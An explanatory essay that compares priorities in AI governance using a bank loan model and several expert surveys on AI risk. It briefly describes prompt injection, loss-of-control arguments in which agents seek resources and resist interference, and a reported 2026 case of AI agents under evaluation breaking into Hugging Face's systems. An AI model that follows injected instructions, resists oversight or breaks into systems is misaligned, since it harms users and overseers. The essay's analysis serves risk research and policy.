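# Priorities for AI governance: explainability, data privacy, adversarial robustness, bias and existential risk compared

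## What are the five issues, and why rank them?

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, technical standards, public spending and company rules. Five of its most prominent problems are explainability, data privacy, adversarial robustness, bias and existential risk. They range in scale from explainability, which may only concern whether a customer can find out why a company turned them down, to existential risk, which concerns whether humanity survives. Work on all five draws on some of the same officials, researchers and funds, so somebody has to decide, openly or by default, which comes first.

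### Four ways a loan model can go wrong

A bank might use a machine-learning model to decide who gets a loan. The bank trains the model on records of past loans that show each borrower's income, debts and address, the purpose of the loan, and whether the borrower repaid it. The model then estimates the chance that each new applicant will repay, and the bank refuses applicants whose estimate falls below a cut-off.

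Explainability is the extent to which people can learn, in terms they can use, why an AI system produced a given output. Suppose a refused applicant calls the bank to ask why. The clerk can see only a score of 0.61 and a cut-off of 0.65. The model is opaque, because the score came from thousands of learned numbers acting together and nobody at the bank can put the reason into words. The applicant therefore cannot tell whether the bank has a wrong figure on file, or whether paying off a credit card would help.

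In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar real case. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the firm used them. The judges suggested that it might help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. So our bank could write "with €3,000 less card debt you would have passed", but could not simply send the applicant a file of the model's parameters.

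Explainability is easily confused with transparency and interpretability. Transparency is the broader term, and covers whether the bank discloses that a model made the decision, what data it trained the model on, and who approved its use. Most AI researchers use "interpretability" to mean research that seeks to understand a model by examining its internal workings. An engineer who traces which components inside the loan model respond to missed payments is doing interpretability research, and may learn much that the applicant is never told. Usage is not settled, though. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability to "why", meaning what the output signifies for the user. Under those definitions, the letter about card debt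 would count largely as interpretability.

Data privacy is control over how AI systems collect, use, leak or infer personal information. The bank might buy applicants' phone records without asking them, reuse loan files for marketing, or infer an illness from pharmacy payments. Information can also leak less obviously, through a model's outputs. In a membership inference attack, an outsider studies those outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the bank trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, an outsider who found a neighbour's record in the data would learn that the neighbour had defaulted.

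Such attacks can work well on tables of records. *Tab-MIA* (2025) tested them on language models trained on tabular data. After the models had made only three passes through the data, the best attacks, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, could pick the training record close to 90% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. *TabPATE* (2026) tested attacks on private records that were given to a ready-made model as worked examples when it was used, rather than as training data. The most powerful attacker, who could also tamper with those examples, identified 75.4% of the records that were present while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were absent. Attackers with less access did worse. Both experiments used large pretrained models, so the figures do not apply directly to a modest scoring model like our bank's.

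Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave correctly when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. For example, a loan applicant might falsify several figures slightly, by the amounts most likely to push the credit score over the cut-off, because inventing a huge salary might look odd. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, simulated this on about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders. Their attacks could alter only fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debts and the stated purpose of the loan.

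The attacks did moderate damage. Without an attack, the models correctly ranked a borrower who repaid against one who defaulted about 90% of the time. Under attack, they did so about 86 to 88% of the time. The attacks that used knowledge of the model's internals also reduced the number of applicants the simplest model marked as likely defaulters, from roughly 17,200 to 15,900. Random changes to the fields hurt the rankings about as much but increased the number of predicted defaulters, which doesn't help a dishonest applicant. In a trial run where every field could be altered, changes of the same size reduced correct rankings to between 74 and 78%. Checking payslips therefore also improves robustness, because it prevents an attacker from altering one of the fields.

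Adversarial robustness is different from ordinary reliability, since a model can fail without being attacked. If the bank trained its model in years of low unemployment and a recession follows, the model may misjudge thousands of honest people. NIST defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and uses "robustness" for holding up across varied circumstances, hostile or not. Adversarial robustness covers only the hostile circumstances. It also overlaps with privacy. According to an OECD summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for NIST, covers three families of attack on predictive systems: evasion (the crafted application), poisoning (tampering with the training data) and privacy attacks. Membership inference is a privacy attack, so a security team and a data protection officer may both consider it their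 responsibility.

Bias means systematic differences in how an AI system treats different groups of people, or in how well it performs for them. For example, a bank might approve seven in ten applicants from one district and five in ten from another, even though both groups are equally likely to repay. This can happen without anyone intending it. Perhaps the bank's loan officers rarely lent in the second district, so the training records include few borrowers from there and the model's estimates for them are poor. Deleting the column for ethnicity may not help if postcode correlates closely with it. Thin credit records are common. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve figure that about 11% of American adults have no credit record or one that yields no score, with Black and Hispanic communities disproportionately affected.

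NIST distinguishes three sources of bias, and the bank could have all of them. The old lending habits are systemic bias, and the lopsided sample is statistical bias. There may also be human bias if staff trust a low score more readily when it matches what they already expected of the applicant. What counts as equal treatment is a separate question, because researchers have several formal definitions that can conflict.

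### Why existential risk concerns other systems

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. No failure of the loan model could cause either. The model performs one narrow task and does nothing between applications. It gives the bank a number to act on, and the bank can switch it off and go back to paper within days. The researchers who worry about existential risk have in mind agents, systems with far broader abilities that make plans, use software tools and take actions on the internet with little human oversight.

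Much of the concern is about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three conditions, none of which the loan model meets. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy them where the systems had the access and opportunity to do damage.

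*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument for why a system would have such a propensity. For a sufficiently goal-directed agent, acquiring resources, staying in operation and resisting interference are useful steps towards almost any objective, so it will tend to take them. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, would remove the danger at its source. Alignment is different from control. A fully aligned system stays controllable, but developers might also keep a misaligned one in check with enough safeguards.

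In February 2026, the experts behind the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable either. An incident that people managed to stop is still a very long way from extinction, and much of the debate among experts is about how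 much such an incident tells us about the risk of extinction.

Catastrophic risks are risks of very large harm, and they include existential risks. Studies set different thresholds for catastrophe, such as a million deaths. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential outcome as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtails its potential. He classed a world war with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, however horrific the war. A Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would also be endurable in this sense, but a permanent one presumably would not, even if humanity survived under it. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), gives another reason not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will die out at some point anyway,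 if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

### What is scarce, and what "first" can mean

Money is the obvious constraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seed grants of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in all, from the UK's AI Security Institute for projects that safeguard societal systems. Private investment in generative AI alone came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Skilled people are scarce too. Someone who can test a credit model for bias could also help test agents for deception, but can't do both at once. Legislatures have limited time for technical bills, and a committee that spends three years negotiating one law has less time for others. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources, including the EU's AI Office, not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources to it from risks with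 stronger evidence.

Calling something a priority can mean at least four things. It can mean more concern, which is what opinion surveys mostly measure, or more money. It can mean a stricter legal duty. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, for example, so our bank would have to meet requirements for risk management, documentation, transparency and human oversight that the seller of a video game would not. It can also mean earlier action, for instance because preparation takes years. The International AI Safety Report makes that point about loss of control, which could require substantial advance work to manage even while its likelihood remains unclear.

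The issues can rank differently by concern, spending and fines. A minister might fear extinction more than anything else on the list and still spend most of the budget on bias audits, because audits need many inspectors. The same minister might keep the heaviest fines in privacy law, where a regulator already exists to collect them. These choices are consistent, but a survey of concern alone would be a misleading guide to what the minister does.

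People who rank problems with some care usually apply four criteria:

- **Likelihood** is the chance that the harm happens. For bias in lending it is high; for extinction, experts disagree widely.
- **Severity** is how bad the harm would be, counting both how many people it reaches and whether they can recover. Likelihood and severity together make up what the International AI Safety Report means by "risk".
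- **Tractability** is how much progress a given amount of extra effort would buy. A grave problem that nobody knows how to reduce may be a poor use of next year's budget.
- **Neglectedness** is how little effort a problem already receives compared with its size. The tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first.

Likelihood and severity measure how large a problem is. Tractability and neglectedness affect how much an extra pound or researcher would achieve, so a ranking based on one pair may change when the other is added.

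### Unlike things on one list

The five issues are awkward to rank because they are not all the same kind of thing. A draft taxonomy by NIST (2021) sorted the qualities people want from AI into technical attributes, perceptions of the system, and broad social values. NIST put explainability under perception because it depends on whether a human can easily understand how the model operates. Privacy and fairness went under values, which NIST thought nobody could measure consistently across domains because they depend so much on context.

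For setting priorities, the distinction between means and ends matters more. Bias and loss of privacy are harms because the person whom the bank wrongly refuses, or whose default becomes known, is worse off. Explainability is mostly a means, valuable largely because people can use an explanation to correct a wrong figure, for example, or notice that postcode is driving refusals. Some would add that a person is owed reasons regardless, and the Austrian customer's legal right to them did not depend on the refusal being mistaken. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, secure or respectful of privacy, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is. So an official who cares only about bias might sensibly fund explainability first.

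Adversarial robustness is a property of a system, and it matters because attackers can exploit a system that lacks it. For the loan model, the result is fraud. The harm can be much greater for an agent with access to email and bank accounts. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

Existential risk is an outcome with many possible causes, including loss of control and the use of AI to help make a biological weapon. A slower route is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many important decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. Some work on the other four issues also addresses these causes. Interpretability research might expose a misaligned goal before deployment, and defences against prompt injection make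 it harder for a criminal to take over a powerful agent. A budget that lists such work under "robustness" or "explainability" will understate spending on existential risk.

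## Which issues do AI researchers say worry them most?

Surveys of AI researchers are the usual evidence for how experts rank these issues, although they measure concern rather than spending or law. In three large surveys, researchers rated a list of problems (2019), estimated the odds of human extinction (2023), and named the one thing that worried them most (2024). The rankings look very different, in large part because the surveys asked different questions.

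### Rating thirteen problems

The oldest survey comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered in September and October 2019. They asked "how important is it for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" each issue over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, on a slider from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

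Nearly every issue scored about 2.5. The top five were bias in criminal justice (2.59), the safety of autonomous vehicles (2.58), critical system failures such as a regional power cut lasting days (2.57), data privacy (2.55) and surveillance (2.53). Fewer than 180 people rated each issue, so each average has a margin of error of at least 0.1, and the differences among the top five are too small to rank them. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that only three issues scored reliably lower than critical system failures: unemployment from automation (2.27), bias in hiring (2.18) and the risks of competition between the US and China (1.77).

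So bias ranked both first and second to last, depending on whether the item was about AI in courts or in recruitment. Both items covered "fairness and transparency", so they also mixed bias with explainability. The list had no item on extinction. The closest was making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, which came tenth at 2.35. Americans in a 2018 public survey rated that item higher, at 2.55. The list also had no item on adversarial robustness, since the one on cyber attacks was about attacks that use AI, not attacks against it.

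Zhang and colleagues also asked whether AI safety research should have more or less priority than it had at the time. In 2019, 68% wanted more, compared with 49% in a similar 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of AI safety research changed between the surveys. The 2016 definition covered research aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks, and its examples included work on long-term existential risk. The 2019 examples were interpretability, robustness to unusual or adversarial inputs, and alignment. A researcher who cared about adversarial robustness but dismissed extinction risk could therefore have supported more safety research in 2019.

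Even so, the rise is probably real. AI Impacts, a research organisation in California that studies the future of AI, kept the 2016 wording and got 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2023 it gave half the respondents an extra example of safety research, about bias, and their answers were no different from the other half's. However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the organisation's own, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions.

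### Naming one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260 responses. Of those respondents, 3,718 answered the open-ended question. The team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

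No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias had 4.5%, privacy, performance, and "alignment and control" had 4.0% each, "black box" (the category for explainability) had 3.8%, and existential risk had 3.4%. "Performance" is a poor match for adversarial robustness because it includes robustness but also covers hallucinations and inaccuracy. The separate security category, which may be a closer match, had 1.2%.

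O'Donovan and colleagues emphasised their finding on existential risk. In their abstract, they write that "only 3%" of researchers prioritise it, and they call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on the long term. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, added that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment.

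The headline is accurate but unfairly singles out one issue. About 126 respondents named existential risk, 149 named privacy and 167 named bias. The standard error of the gap between two shares of the same sample is roughly the square root of their sum divided by the number of answers. For privacy and existential risk, that is √(0.074 ÷ 3,718), or about 0.45 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 0.9 points either way. The gap is 0.6 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap between bias and existential risk is 1.1 points, just outside its margin, but among 51 categories a few pairs will differ by that much through luck. These calculations are also only valid for a random sample of AI researchers, which the respondents were not.

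Existential risk ranks sixteenth in the table and privacy joint ninth, but only 0.6 percentage points separate them, so the headline "only 4% of AI researchers prioritise privacy" would have been just as fair as one about existential risk. The data do support the claim that existential risk came well behind malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs. Explainability, privacy, adversarial robustness and bias also came well behind those four, though the gap between bias and jobs was smaller than the others.

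The choice of categories also affects the ranking. "Existential risk" and "alignment and control" are closely related, and their combined share lies somewhere between 4.0% and 7.4%, because an answer about losing control of a rogue AI could have gone into both. At 7.4%, they would rank fourth, just above jobs. Merging other related categories would raise their shares too. Bias and inequality together would come to between 4.5% and 8.3%. The top category, malicious use, might include both people who fear phishing emails and people who fear engineered pandemics, which would count as a catastrophic risk.

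Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%) but made up only 18% of the sample, so a more balanced sample would probably have moved bias up a little. The team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means AI with human-level ability in every area, is inevitable. About half (51%) agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, 5% named privacy and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1%, 2% and 10%. The privacy figures don't fit a simple split between believers in AGI who worry about the future and sceptics who worry about the present.

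O'Donovan and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible harms to tick, taken from a British government survey of the public. Disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three for both researchers and the public. Few researchers mentioned privacy when asked to write down one worry, but a form of data privacy reached the top three when it was listed.

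The two groups differed much more over benefits. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the public in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that these experts were also more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. Pew asked broadly how people felt about AI's effects on different parts of society, so its survey is a better guide to general attitudes than to how people rank the five issues.

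### Giving odds on extinction

The figure people quote most often comes from AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. They divided respondents at random among three versions of a question about extinction. In the first version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%, so some respondents must have given far higher numbers.

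The second version asked about the same outcome but only where it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median there was 10%. The third set a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The 10% is inconsistent with the first version's 5%, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, and one way can't be likelier than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, which may explain part of the gap, and mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% should not be given much weight.

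About half of the respondents (1,345), chosen at random, also judged how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the journal version of October 2025, Grace and colleagues report the shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses: 73%
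- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- worsening economic inequality: 71%

When ranked by "extreme" concern alone, bias that makes unjust situations worse came sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals came seventh. None of the 11 scenarios was about privacy, explainability or adversarial robustness. Grace and colleagues note that they can't tell whether people chose a scenario because it seemed likely or because it seemed disastrous. Likelihood and severity are two of the four criteria that a careful ranking has to assess separately.

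Elsewhere in the survey, researchers answered a forecasting question about explainability, and 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

The survey question most useful for setting priorities has had less attention. It summarised a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system may do what people literally ask for but not what they really want, a version of the alignment problem. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The survey gives no reason, but perhaps they thought the problem was still too hard to make progress on, or too far off.

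### The dispute over the 2023 survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers objected to the extinction result. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Others were uneasy that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly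 focused on AI as an existential threat.

O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and most respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey asked about extinction. The best evidence in the reply is that people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause.

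That answers the objection that worried people dominated the sample. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as everyone else, 5% may just be what a careful person writes for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to only some of the questions. All respondents answered one question in which they had to assume human-level machines and estimate the likelihood of various long-run outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three questions specifically about extinction did not include the assumption. If the assumption had inflated people's fears, the answers to the first question should have been higher, but the median was also 5% and the mean was 9%, well below 16.2%.

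Mitchell's objection is harder to answer, because checks on who replied can't correct for whom AI Impacts invited. Including researchers from the ethics conferences would probably have moved bias up the list of scenarios, but it might not have changed the extinction median much unless there were many of them.

Grace also criticised the rival survey, putting its response rate at 4% against 15% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started their survey, while about 4% ended up in the final dataset. If we count only people who finished, the rates are roughly 5% for their survey and 14% for AI Impacts. In both surveys, the great majority of the researchers invited did not respond.

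Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough and that experts contradict themselves when the wording changes. It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind rather than some lasting loss of human power. But the survey does establish the narrower conclusion Grace defends, that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction.

### How the question shapes the ranking

The table shows how each of the five issues fared.

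| Issue | Rated from 0 to 3, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Named as the main worry, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | AI Impacts survey, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | no separate item | 3.8% | 61% doubt that users will know systems' true reasons in 2028 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 4.0% | no scenario |
| Adversarial robustness | no item | 1.2% (security), or part of 4.0% (performance) | no scenario |
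| Bias | 2.59 in criminal justice, 2.18 in hiring | 4.5% | sixth of 11 scenarios by extreme concern |
| Existential risk | no item; alignment 2.35 | 3.4%; alignment and control 4.0% | median probability of 5% or 10% |

One person could produce all three patterns without changing their mind. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI is certain to spread more false information, that biased hiring software already denies people jobs, and that there is a 5% chance of AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity. If asked to rate each issue, they might call all three very important. If asked for one worry, they might write "misinformation", because it is the most certain and visible. They would put the odds of extinction or disempowerment at 5%, a figure that would attract news coverage.

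Each format also has a weakness. Ratings let respondents call every issue important, so the scores bunch together near the top. They are better for identifying issues that experts would drop, and in 2019 the clearest candidate was competition between the US and China. Asking respondents to name one worry forces them to choose but records nothing about their other concerns. If every researcher considered extinction the second most serious problem, it would score zero.

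A probability carries more information than a level of concern, but AI Impacts asked for the probability of a catastrophe and not, for example, the probability that a bank's model would discriminate against applicants. As a result, people could quote a percentage for extinction but only a level of concern for bias. A probability also leaves out how bad the harm would be, and people are poor at choosing between small numbers. In its reply, AI Impacts mentions a 2023 experiment in which people first read how likely some rare events are (death by lightning, for example, at 1 in 300,000) and then gave their own odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace responds that only one study has found this effect, and that it is hard to see why someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would write 5%. I find an effect that large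 hard to dismiss, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone discards the ordinary answers.

Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues describe, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who put the chance at 2% might well have agreed that it was plausible. Even within one study, the same experts can rank risks differently depending on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, overreliance on AI came eighth among their top concerns and twentieth by severity.

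None of the three surveys included a question about how tractable each of the five issues is. The closest was the question about Russell's argument, where answers about the problem's importance diverged from answers about the value of working on it today.

### Answers from before 2026

All three surveys are also old by the standards of the field, since the researchers answered in autumn 2019, October 2023 and summer 2024. None of them knew that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI would break into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, or how quickly AI's abilities would grow. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's AI to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. People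 who misjudged the pace of progress that badly might give different odds on extinction today, though we can't infer from the error alone how far the odds would move.

There is little newer evidence. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for researchers' views. Kauk put the same extinction question to 241 language models, but their answers can't replace a new survey of researchers because they probably reflect training data that includes the published polls.

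*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. This looks like a large shift towards caution, though some of the change may come from the wording, because the 2023 question asked about optimism and did not offer a complete stop.

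Prominent researchers have also become more outspoken. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But public warnings come from people who choose to give them, and self-selection can make a large difference. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5% before anyone had spoken, about three times the researchers' average in 2023.

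## What order results when experts score severity and tractability?

None of those surveys scored all five issues on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest. In this Delphi study, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk, rather than AI researchers in general, how much harm each of 24 risks was likely to do by 2030. The specialists answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. They put the risks most closely tied to human extinction at or near the top for severity. The researchers did not ask how tractable each risk is, so an official can't tell from the resulting order where the next dollar would do the most good.

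### How the study worked

Participants needed two years' experience working on AI risk or at least three substantial contributions to the field. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. They estimated severity only for the risks in which they said they had expertise. Lack of transparency had the most experts (163) and environmental harm had the fewest (34).

For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who felt sure that a risk would do moderate damage might put 90 points on "substantial" and divide the other ten among the remaining levels. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without adding AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective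 efforts to reduce the risks.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, the team showed participants how everyone else had answered, along with anonymous comments, and let them change their ratings. Anonymity means a junior researcher need not defer to a famous one, and repetition lets people who misread a definition correct themselves. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. For severity, the team averaged the final answers without trying to establish a consensus.

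*Severity × Likelihood*, by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains how the points become a score. Each level has a value from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the score is the average value weighted by the points. Suppose a risk has 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The levels contribute 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5, for a score of 3.1.

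The estimated chance of catastrophe is worth reading alongside this score, because very different forecasts can produce the same average. One participant gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe harm and none for catastrophic harm, which comes to 3.3. An expert who thought catastrophe more likely than not, and gave some other risk 57.5 points for catastrophic harm and 42.5 for negligible harm, would also produce 3.3. The scores match because each level of harm scores one higher than the last, even though the minimum financial loss for catastrophic harm ($100 billion) is a thousand times the minimum for severe harm ($100 million).

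### The most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The range after each probability is its 95% confidence interval.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
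| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | no more than 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a tool, for example to write malware or design a bioweapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. The two overlap heavily, since an AI system that helps someone make a virus could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" means a race among companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

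The average scores differ by only 0.05 and the intervals overlap, so the order within the top five is not worth arguing about. These are also not the five risks with the highest chance of catastrophe, although *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) presented them that way. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%, well above the figure for false information.

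### Where the five issues came

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines all 24 categories, and the five issues map onto eight of them. Some of the matches are loose. Adversarial robustness falls partly under "lack of capability or robustness", which covers ordinary unreliability, and partly under "security vulnerabilities", which covers attacks on AI systems. Existential risk most closely matches misalignment and dangerous capabilities, but both also cover lesser harms, and no category is specifically about extinction.

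| Issue | Categories in the Delphi study | Experts in each category | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 5–10% |
| Data privacy | loss of privacy | 106 | 5–10% |
| Adversarial robustness | security vulnerabilities; lack of capability or robustness | 103; 127 | 5–10% each |
| Bias | unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | 100; 89 | 5–10% each |
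| Existential risk | dangerous capabilities; misalignment | 120; 125 | 12%; 9% |

Dangerous capabilities ranked highest in severity. None of the categories for the other four issues reached the top five, so each had an average severity of 3.44 or less.

With mitigations, the gaps are small. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Misalignment therefore fell in the same 5–10% range as the categories for explainability, privacy, adversarial robustness and bias.

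Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the ratings for different risks come from different groups of people. However, all 272 participants saw the full list when choosing up to three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of participants, about half the share that chose weapons and cyberattacks.

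The order also depends on the sector, so a hospital regulator and a defence ministry could both follow these experts and start with different issues. Participants rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each risk. They gave high ratings to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI for health care; to fraud, security vulnerabilities and failures of AI systems for finance; and to dangerous capabilities and weapons for national security.

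Participants thought governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing the risks, and that users and the wider public were most vulnerable to them. Some disagreed on particular issues. One argued that privacy is mainly the deployer's responsibility, because the deployer decides what data to send to the model, how long to keep it and what to promise customers. If that is right, a privacy regulator should start with the bank that deploys a model rather than the company that built it.

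### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defines catastrophe much more broadly than the opening of Axios's report suggests. Axios put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". MIT FutureTech's scale describes each level of severity for ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, systemic oppression on a global scale, or a total surveillance state. If a risk might cause several kinds of harm, participants had to rate it by whichever reached the highest level. An expert who expected AI to add $100 billion to the cost of cybercrime, without killing anybody, should have called that catastrophic.

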